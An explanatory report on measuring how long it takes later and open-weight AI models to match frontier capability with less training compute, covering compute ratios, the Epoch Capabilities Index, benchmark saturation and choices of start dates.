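# How Long Frontier AI Capabilities Take to Be Matched with Far Less Training Compute

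## What a catch-up lag is and why it is measured

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Fifteen months later, in June 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2-72B, which scores almost the same on a broad index of AI capability but took about a seventh as much computation to train.

The fifteen months are a catch-up lag, the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a later model of some specified kind reaching it. The saving is a compute ratio, the leading model's training compute divided by that of the model that matched it. The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records on several hundred AI models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the group fits statistically to results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with rules for scoring the answers. The first version of GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.96 and Qwen2-72B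 has 125.71. The error ranges around both scores are several points wide, so the two models are equal only to within the index's precision.

A more recent pair gives nearly the same ratio. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.00 in Epoch AI's data, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores 149.73 with a little over a seventh of the training compute. The lag was eight and a half months, compared with fifteen for the earlier pair, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend. Epoch also labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 "Speculative", and if the true number were half as large, the ratio would be about 3.4 instead of just under 7.

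A frontier model is one that scores highest on the chosen scale when it comes out, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, even though its training run was one of the largest on record. When it came out in February 2025, it scored below o1, which was already two months old. A lag measured from GPT-4.5 therefore has the wrong starting date and probably an inflated compute ratio.

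Much of the interest in these figures comes from rules that apply only to models trained with more than a fixed number of operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-4 but not Qwen2-72B. Barnett (2025) warns in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that, in the longer run, if dangerous capabilities need less and less compute, governments may be unable to monitor all the hardware that could produce them.

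### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (FLOP/s, with which people often confuse it, is the speed of a piece of hardware.) For language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model forward takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

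A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch lists 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2-70B, a Meta model with about that many parameters and training tokens.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the active parameters, meaning those that a given token uses, because each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total but 17 billion active ones, so using the total would overstate its training compute more than twentyfold. Llama 4 Scout also has 17 billion active parameters, but only 109 billion in total. Epoch AI estimates that Scout nonetheless took nearly twice as much compute to train, 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP compared with 2.2 × 10²⁴ for Maverick. Scout took more because it was trained on more text.

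The formula covers a single training run. It leaves out earlier experiments and the compute that went into any other model whose outputs served as training data.

### What the word "lag" can refer to

Three waiting times go by the same name, and a figure for one of them is no guide to the others.

Many people who ask about lag want to know when an open-weight model matches the frontier. Their question is about access, since anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, scores above GPT-4 on the ECI and so counts as a match after sixteen months. It widened access, but training it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

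Others want to know when a model with fewer parameters matches the original, usually because they care about what will run on a cheap machine. But a model with fewer parameters doesn't necessarily take much less compute to train. Llama 3-8B came out nine months after Llama 2-70B, which was not a frontier model, and scores slightly higher with about a ninth of the parameters. Training it took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, only about a tenth less than Llama 2-70B. Meta achieved this score with a small model by training it for much longer, on 15 trillion tokens (by the formula, 7.2 × 10²³ divided by 6 × 8 billion). Llama 3.1-8B, released three months later, took about one and a half times the training compute of Llama 2-70B.

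The remaining question, which bears on compute thresholds, is when a model reaches the same level with less training compute. The answer depends on how much less. Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4 after fifteen months at a compute ratio of 7, and Microsoft's Phi-4 passed GPT-4's score after twenty-one months at a ratio of about 23. Both are correct lags for GPT-4, so anyone who quotes one should also give the ratio.

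### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

The training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls as model designs, training methods and data improve, which researchers call algorithmic or software progress. This progress has two measures that are easy to confuse. Catch-up progress is the factor by which the minimum training compute for a fixed capability level falls each year. Progress at the frontier is how much more can be achieved with the same compute, and therefore how much the best models improve without additional hardware.

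Catch-up progress can be observed. With a list of models, their release dates, scores and compute estimates, anyone can look for the model that reached each score level with the least training compute, and track how that minimum changes over time. Measuring frontier progress involves a counterfactual. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, frame it as a comparison between training a model with today's methods and scaling up the methods of several years ago until they reach the same result. Nobody scales up the old methods this way, because it would take a great deal of compute to produce an out-of-date model. Researchers can instead train a series of small models with the old method, fit a curve of performance against compute, and extend the curve.

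In a simple picture the two measures agree. An essay on software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter draws capability as a line that rises with the logarithm of training compute, and an improvement in software as a shift of the whole line to the left. If the shift is fivefold, an old level costs a fifth as much, and a developer who keeps the old budget gets what would earlier have taken five times the compute. (Researchers call this larger figure effective compute.)

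The agreement depends on the old and new lines being parallel, and the essay gives evidence that they sometimes are not. The small-scale experiments it reports compare the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. So the size of an efficiency gain can depend on the amount of training compute, and a rate measured from models that match old capability levels with little compute may not hold for the largest training runs.

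There are also reasons to expect catch-up to be the faster of the two. The most concrete is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DistilBERT, an early case that the same essay describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of BERT's training compute, though the 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT itself. A teacher model helps a lot in reaching its own level, but it is much less clear that it helps in going beyond that level. A follower also knows that the level is reachable, which the leader did not know, and may have read how the leader reached it. Finally, a leader in a hurry may have used more compute than the level required, in which case some of the apparent progress afterward is only the removal of waste.

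Hernandez and Brown, however, argue that measuring catch-up progress from the day a capability first appears leaves out the ideas that made it feasible in the first place. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to AlphaGo's strength at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo or more, though they call this number a conjecture. If their general point is right, catch-up figures understate how much algorithms have contributed to AI as a whole. The figures can still be the right ones for someone who wants to know when an existing capability will take far less compute to train.

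### The first well-known measurement

The same paper by Hernandez and Brown, then both at OpenAI, contains the measurement that made this way of counting familiar. Their fixed level was the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained a series of later designs, mostly from public code, and counted the compute each used to reach that accuracy. They calculated this by multiplying the number of operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and the number of passes.

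Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, the second version of ShuffleNet 25 times less, and EfficientNet-b0 44 times less. EfficientNet-b0's savings came mainly from needing 22 times fewer passes through the data, and each pass also used half as much compute.

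The factor of 44 is sensitive to details of how it was measured. AlexNet trained for 90 passes, but after 62 it had already reached 78.8%, within a third of a point of its final accuracy. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the factor would have been 30 if training had stopped there. A small change to the later models' training schedule, which made the size of the learning steps decline more smoothly, often changed the measured gain by a factor of two to four but made no meaningful difference to those models' final accuracy. Later estimates are probably also sensitive to the exact performance target.

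The training compute needed to match ResNet-50, a later and more accurate classifier, halved every 17 months, close to the 16 months for AlexNet. The rate varied more between tasks. In machine translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving about every six months. Rates were faster still for Go and the video game Dota, but these were measured over a year or less and came from single research groups, and the researchers warn against reading them as the pace of a whole field. For language models, the published rates vary widely, and most are faster than the one for AlexNet.

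### Why the leader can stay ahead

Followers will not necessarily catch up with the leader just because the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why with a model of investment and performance. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, and those operations produce a performance of *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Here *f*ₕ represents the price of hardware and *f*ₐ the quality of algorithms. As both functions improve over time, the investment needed for a fixed performance falls (the access effect) and the performance from a fixed investment rises (the performance effect). Both effects come from the same shift in the curve of performance against investment, and the leader benefits from that shift as much as anyone.

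Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach any given capability level halves every year, and that a follower always has an eighth of the leader's compute. The follower reaches the leader's present level in three years, but by then the leader has made three more years of progress. The lag stays at three years as long as the ratio between their budgets stays the same. If the leader also doubles its compute every year and the follower does not, the lag rises to four years for the model the leader trains one year from now, and it keeps growing after that.

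Pilz and colleagues measure efficiency in dollars, which captures cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, so their rates are not interchangeable with rates in FLOP. To match ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold saving in operations, while entrants in a public contest had cut the cost in dollars 184-fold.

The basic model assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that each developer has only the models it trains itself. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leading developers have raised their spending steeply, from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, and have stopped publishing their methods. Both changes should lengthen the lag. Releasing a model's parameters should shorten it, because people who could never have trained the model get its capability at once.

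The forces that shorten the lag appear to be strong. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If training compute differs tenfold and the compute needed to match a given capability falls threefold a year, the rate Barnett cites for language models, the simple model predicts a lag of about two years. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models in early 2026 at four months. The comparison is loose, because a company's total spending is not the compute of one training run and those two companies are not the whole open-weight field. Still, the difference is large, and faster catch-up progress, distillation and borrowed methods could all help explain it.

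Pilz and colleagues describe how followers can catch up with the leader when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so better algorithms can barely improve the leader's results but can still help others catch up. A benchmark also has a ceiling, which is a perfect score. Once the leader is near it, the measured lag will shrink even if the leader's real abilities are still growing.

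## Choosing a capability scale that is not saturated

Measuring a lag requires a rule for when a later model has matched the frontier model. The simplest rule is that the later model reaches the same score on a single benchmark. This rule underestimates the lag once the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

For example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models look equally capable on MaScQA, a test of materials science, where they score 94.8% and 94.9%. They are 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of harder problems from materials research.

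### What a high score hides

Percentage points are a misleading unit near the top of a scale. A model that improves from 96% to 98% has cut its errors in half, while one that improves from 50% to 52% has removed only one error in twenty-five. A better unit is the log-odds of a score *p*, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Raising a score from 96% to 98% increases its log-odds from ln(96/4) = 3.18 to ln(98/2) = 3.89, a gain of 0.71. Raising it from 50% to 52% increases its log-odds from 0 to 0.08. A gain of two percentage points near the top of the scale is therefore about nine times as large in log-odds as the same gain in the middle.

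Converting scores to log-odds helps, but it can't recover differences that the benchmark didn't measure. On a test of 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 98% gets about ten wrong, give or take three (one standard deviation). In log-odds, that is an error of about 0.3 in either direction, compared with about 0.09 for a model at 50%. The two Qwen models are only 0.02 apart in log-odds on MaScQA, so no conversion would have revealed the difference found on FrontierMat.

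The real maximum is also often below 100%. Some benchmarks have many errors in their questions or answer keys, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that these errors limit the score any model can achieve. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, so the maximum is 98%, and two models score 96% and 97%. Measured against 100%, their log-odds differ by 0.30. Measured against 98%, the better model missed one point and the other missed two, so the difference is ln(97/1) − ln(96/2) = 0.70, more than twice as large.

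Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter much less when scores are low. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the organizers removed errors that the public had reported, along with questions that a web search easily answered, and finalized the set at 2,500 questions in April 2025. Scores stayed similar after these changes, probably because no model was then near the maximum score.

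A benchmark that is too hard for every model can't rank them any better than a saturated one, because they all score at the floor. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, which would both score 0% on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath although GPT-2 is much more capable. FrontierMat, too, has 129 problems that none of the general-purpose models could solve. Those problems leave room for later models to improve, but they can't rank the present ones. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

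A benchmark can go from too hard to too easy quickly. Humanity's Last Exam was a response to models scoring above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). In 2025, the hardest level of FrontierMath was among the most difficult benchmarks Ho and colleagues examined. The following year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported scores of 98% on that level and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

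The test conditions must also be the same for scores to be comparable. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, depending on the software that connects it to the games. The lower score comes from a standard setup in which the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep, and the higher score comes from a setup that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Comparing a follower's score from the first setup with the leader's score from the second would show a lag due mostly to the difference in software.

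### How the ECI combines easy and hard benchmarks

Since no single benchmark stays useful for long, a measurement that spans several years needs a way to join benchmarks together. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b* follows

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

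*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and models go from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them over a narrow range of capability.

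Taking the log-odds of both sides turns the formula's curve into a straight line, α(*C* − *D*), so equal steps in capability produce equal steps in log-odds on any one benchmark.

Models that have taken more than one benchmark link the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose, with every slope equal to 1, that an old model has taken only an easy benchmark and scores 50%, while a new model has taken only a hard one and scores 70%. These two scores can't be compared directly, but a third model has taken both benchmarks, scoring 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Its log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, so the hard benchmark must be 3.58 units more difficult. The new model is 0.85 units above the hard benchmark's difficulty and the old model is level with the easy benchmark's, so the new model is about 4.4 units above the old one.

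Real data are noisier than this, so the researchers estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The capabilities and difficulties start at 0 and the slopes at 1. A standard optimization routine then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values.

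The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding 5 to every *C* and *D* leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every *C* and *D* while halving every α. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about ambiguous sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale the first version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The public ECI uses the same method with newer data and a different scale. In Epoch AI's table those two models are 24 points apart, so one unit in the paper is roughly 23 ECI points.

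Saturated benchmarks distort such a fit very little. At a predicted score of 98%, a change in capability moves the score only about a thirteenth as much as it does at 50%, so the estimate of *C* depends almost entirely on harder benchmarks. This holds only while some benchmarks are still hard for the best models and enough models have been tested on them. Ho and colleagues suspect that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high, because few models have yet scored well on them.

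The scale also lets us express the effect of saturation in time. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the 0.71-unit gap between scores of 96% and 98% corresponds to over fifteen months of frontier progress, while the 0.08-unit gap between 50% and 52% corresponds to less than two months. A steeper benchmark would shorten both periods, but the first would still be about nine times as long as the second. Treating scores within two points of each other as equal can therefore cause an error of more than a year near the top of a benchmark.

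### One number for many abilities

The main weakness of the ECI is that it assumes a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and adopt it for simplicity, but it is a fairly good approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predicted scores match the actual scores with an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The capability score is also closely related to an outside measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. The R² for that relationship is 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

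The exceptions differ by developer. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models show the reverse. In nearly the same data, Greg Burnham found a second dimension, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strength in coding with weakness in vision and mathematics. Two models with the same ECI can therefore differ widely in a single skill. A set of coding benchmarks may be better than a general index for estimating when followers will match the leader at writing software.

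The scale also depends on which benchmarks it includes. The method uses each model's average score on a benchmark, not its results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Ho and colleagues think their collection leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

Finally, ECI scores change when Epoch AI adds data and repeats the fit. In the 2025 paper, o3-mini (2.29) is slightly ahead of o1 (2.28), which is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4 (2.26). Epoch AI's 2026 table reverses the order, with o3-mini at 141.63, o1 at 142.83 and Claude Opus 4 at 143.37. Part of the change may come from the newer table giving each model one score for all its reasoning settings. These differences are well within the error ranges, but if a lag ends at the first higher score, a tiny revision can change it by several months. Anyone who publishes a lag should keep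 a dated copy of the table used to calculate it.

### Plain averages and their versions

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler composite. Its Intelligence Index averages scores from a set of benchmarks that the company revises from time to time. A plain average is easy to check, and testing a new model doesn't change older models' scores, as it can with the ECI. But it requires every model to have results on the same benchmarks, and it doesn't reduce the influence of saturated ones.

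Suppose an index averages four benchmarks, two of them saturated. The leader is ten points ahead of a follower on the two unsaturated benchmarks and level on the others, so the index shows a gap of five points. The publisher then replaces the saturated benchmarks with harder ones, on which the leader is also ten points ahead. The gap doubles to ten points, although neither model has changed.

Scores for both models will also fall, because the new benchmarks are harder. A target such as "60 on the index" therefore means a different level of capability in each version. A lag is valid only if both models were scored on the same version, which may require retesting the frontier model. Retesting can be impossible if the model is closed and its developer has withdrawn it.

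### Fresh benchmarks for each period

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, tried to avoid saturation by changing benchmarks over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three periods and tests each period's models on benchmarks that suited the time. Within each period, the best result on each benchmark is set to 100, the other results are scaled to it, and the scores are averaged with equal weight. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself.

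The capability scale for the early scaling period, from 2022 to 2024, uses four tests of school mathematics, short programs, trivia and general knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the open-weight Llama 2-70B scored 39.9. Llama 3.1-405B closed that gap with a score of 86 in July 2024, about seventeen months after OpenAI made GPT-3.5 Turbo available to developers in March 2023.

The reasoning period began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The tests now included competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, which Cloutier and colleagues kept despite its known faults because no similar test could replace it. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025, after 8.5 months, with a score of 78.

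The benchmarks for the current agentic period, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, cover programming, online research and customer service in banking. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 56.3 and took 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2, from Zhipu AI, scored 72.4 and took six months to pass OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the closing time halves with each period and call the trend "remarkably consistent". But three periods give only two ratios, and the second depends on which model marks the start of the last period. If that model is Claude Opus 4.5, the closing time falls from 8.5 months to 4.8, a drop of 44%, which is fairly close to half, but the drop is only 29% if the period starts with GPT-5.2. They chose Claude Opus 4.5 because most experts do, based on its reliability in use. However, their composite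 doesn't measure reliability in use, and GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on their own benchmarks.

On the ECI, Claude Opus 4.5 was never a frontier model. It scores 149.89 and came out on November 24, 2025, six days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.45. GPT-5 had already reached 150.00 that August. Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.60, passed GPT-5's level 8.4 months after GPT-5 came out, almost exactly the closing time in the reasoning period. By the central estimates, it had not yet matched Gemini 3 Pro. The ECI is broader than the agentic composite, so the two could reasonably give different results, but the halving clearly depends on the choice of scale and starting model.

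Measuring the closing time from one chosen model also doesn't account for how far the frontier moves in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues report that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first period to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each closing time by this interval gives a rough count of how many releases behind the followers were.

| Period | Starting model | Open-weight match | Closing time | Closing time in release intervals |
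|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1-405B | about 17 months | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 2.9 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 3.6 |

By this count, the followers have not gained on the leaders. The count is imperfect because frequent releases may each be a smaller step forward. Still, it suggests that much of the drop in closing times could come from both sides releasing more often.

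The starting gaps also differ. Followers began 35.8 points behind in the first period and 12.1 behind in the second, and a smaller gap should take less time to close at the same speed. The points are not strictly comparable, because each period has its own scale. Measuring to a release date will also sometimes overstate the time needed to catch up. Llama 3.1-405B beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so a weaker open-weight model released some months earlier might have matched GPT-3.5 Turbo.

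Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Kimi K3 scores higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to better products around the model and partly to public benchmarks, whose tasks developers can imitate in training. They also consider whether safety testing makes recent lags look short by delaying the release of closed models. They answer that such delays are not new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release.

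Using fresh benchmarks is a sound response to saturation within a period, but the periods then no longer share a scale, so a trend across them compares closing times for different kinds of achievement. This approach also needs a continuing supply of new benchmarks. SemiAnalysis released another one, GDPx, in November 2026, three months after the study. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. Measuring a lag with GDPx would require running the older frontier models on it as well.

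### Equal on one try, unequal over many

Two models that get the same share of questions right may not be equally dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Under the strictest scoring, a model tries each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all sixteen answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

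The five best models score between 96% and 98% on a single try, but between 80.5% (Google's Gemini 4 Carbon) and 92.4% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) under the sixteen-answer rule. The most lenient scoring, which requires only one right answer in several tries, is useless for comparing the top models. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the top twelve all score at least 99.3% on it.

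The stricter scoring widens the spread among the five leaders only from about 0.7 to 1.1 in log-odds, so much of the difference was already present in the single-try scores, compressed into two percentage points. Without new questions, the stricter scoring moves the results to a part of the scale where they are easier to tell apart.

It also reflects how a model's errors are distributed, which the single-try score leaves out. Astra scores 97.8% on a single try. If each answer were an independent draw, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. It manages 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families that it often gets wrong. A model with the same single-try score but errors scattered over many families would do much worse under the strict rule. The difference matters to someone who wants to hand over a routine task without checking each result.

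Open-weight models that match closed ones on a single try may still be less consistent. Kelly and colleagues' main comparison can't show whether they are, because its twelve models all come from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The way they chose the questions would also complicate the test. They kept an original question only if at least one of five existing models, all from the same three companies, got it wrong at least once in four tries. A model from another developer might therefore look more consistent than it is, because the questions weren't selected for its weaknesses.

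### When a benchmark can time a lag

A workable rule is to use a benchmark only if the frontier model and the model that matches it both score between 20% and 80% of the way from chance to the real ceiling. On a four-option test with 3% bad answer keys, that means scores from about 39% to 83%. Within these limits, one point of score represents at most about 1.6 times as much capability as it does at the midpoint. The exact cut-offs are a matter of judgment, but the factor rises to about 13 at 98% of the way to the ceiling.

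The frontier model should also score clearly higher than the models it overtook. If its predecessor scored nearly the same, the results don't show when the new level of capability first appeared, so the lag has no definite start date. The models being compared should be tested on the same version of the benchmark, with the same number of attempts and comparable software around them. If the scale combines several benchmarks, researchers should check each one for saturation and see whether the lag changes when the saturated ones are left out.

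Sometimes the only benchmark that both models have been scored on is saturated. The time the follower took to match the leader's score is then a minimum for the lag, because the follower may still have been well behind in capability.

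## Timing the gap between open-weight and closed models

Measuring an open-weight lag starts with a list of models that gives their scores, their release dates and whether anyone can download them. The list is split into open-weight and closed models, and each group is narrowed to the models that scored higher than every earlier model in that group. On a graph, each group's best score so far rises in steps.

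Next, choose an open-weight model, usually the one with the highest score, and look back along the closed staircase for the first model that scored at least as high. If the open-weight model came out on date *D* with score *S*, and *T* is the earliest date on which a closed model had a score of *S* or more, then

lag = *D* − *T*

Two people working from the same table can get estimates of the gap that differ by a factor of three, because the procedure leaves several choices open.

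### The lag of Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. Its ECI of 151.60 is the highest of any open-weight model in Epoch AI's table, which runs to late May. Around that score, the closed staircase has these steps:

| Closed model | Release date | ECI | Age when Kimi K2.6 came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.00 | 8.4 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.21 | 6.4 months |
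| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.45 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.19 | 4.3 months |

The formula gives a lag of 5.0 months because Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to score at least as high as K2.6. K2.6 beat both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which scored only 0.21 points more than GPT-5. Measuring from GPT-5's release instead would give 8.4 months, the time open-weight models took to pass GPT-5's level.

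Five months is the low end of a range. The highest closed-model score jumps from 150.21 to 153.45, and K2.6's score of 151.6 falls between them. If the closed frontier had risen steadily between the releases that set those two scores, it would have passed 151.6 in late October, and the lag would be 5.8 months. The formula gives a shorter lag because it always counts from the later release, as if the open-weight model had matched that release's score.

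Missing scores can matter more. Epoch's table has no ECI for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a closed model from August 1, 2025. If it would have scored at least 151.6, K2.6's lag would be 8.6 months. Checking which strong closed models have no score helps in judging whether to trust a lag.

The lag could also be shorter, given the error ranges. K2.6's range is 148.4 to 159.3 and Gemini 3 Pro's is 150.8 to 161.4, so the two models may well be equal. If a statistical tie counts as a match, the lag is measured from the last day on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than K2.6. If K2.6 ties with Gemini 3 Pro but not with GPT-5.2 Pro, that day is December 10, just before GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro came out, and the lag is 4.3 months. If K2.6 also ties with GPT-5.2 Pro, which led until February 4, the lag is 2.5 months.

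### Which date starts the clock

A closed model has several dates that could start the clock. Its developer finishes training it, may announce it or give it to selected users, and later opens it to everyone. These dates can be months apart. For OpenAI's o3, Epoch's table has a publication date of December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced the model, and a release date of April 16, 2025. The first open-weight model in the table to score above o3 is Kimi K2.5, from January 27, 2026. Measured from the release, the lag is 9.4 months, and measured from the announcement it is 13.2. (The model that OpenAI released may also have differed from the one it had announced.)

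Open-weight models have a similar problem on a smaller scale. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own paid service on October 23, 2026, and Willison (2026) noted that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had promised the weights by November 4. Until the weights came out, K3.1 Pro was in practice a closed model. A measure of access should therefore use the November date, while a measure of how quickly Moonshot caught up should use the October date, or the end of training if Moonshot ever publishes it.

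The lag should be measured using the same event for both models, whether that is the end of training or public release. Measuring from the end of a closed model's training to an open-weight model's public release adds the open-weight developer's testing time to the lag.

For most purposes the general release date is the best choice, because it is public and nearly every model has one. The end of training is closer to when the capability first existed, but developers rarely disclose that date.

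### Looking forward and looking back

On July 23, 2024, Llama 3.1-405B became the first open-weight model to score above the original GPT-4 on the ECI, sixteen months after GPT-4's release. By the look-back formula, however, it was only 33 days behind, because the first closed model to score above it was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on June 20. Llama 3.1-405B also scored above GPT-4o, released in May.

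The 16-month and 33-day figures are both right. People waited 16 months for an open-weight model better than GPT-4, and when Llama 3.1-405B came out, they had to go back 33 days to find closed models that were no better than it. The figures differ so much because Llama 3.1-405B passed several closed models at once, and GPT-4 was the oldest of them.

*How far behind are open models?* sets a series of thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks. For each threshold, it measures the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

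If an open-weight model matches a September 2024 closed model in January 2025, it isn't obvious which month the gap should be dated to. Dating it to September gives a forward-looking measure of how long that month's best closed model would stay ahead, while dating it to January gives a backward-looking measure of how far behind open-weight models were. Most people probably want the forward-looking measure, but it isn't known yet for the newest closed models, and leaving those models out biases the average.

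Averaging only the lags that have already ended makes the gap look too short. Suppose a third of capability levels take open-weight models four months to match, a third take eight and a third take twelve, for a true average of eight. Among the levels that closed models first reached six months ago, only the four-month lags have ended, so the measured average is four. This bias is greatest for the most recent levels, so a graph of forward-looking lags will bend downward toward the present even if open-weight models are not catching up any faster.

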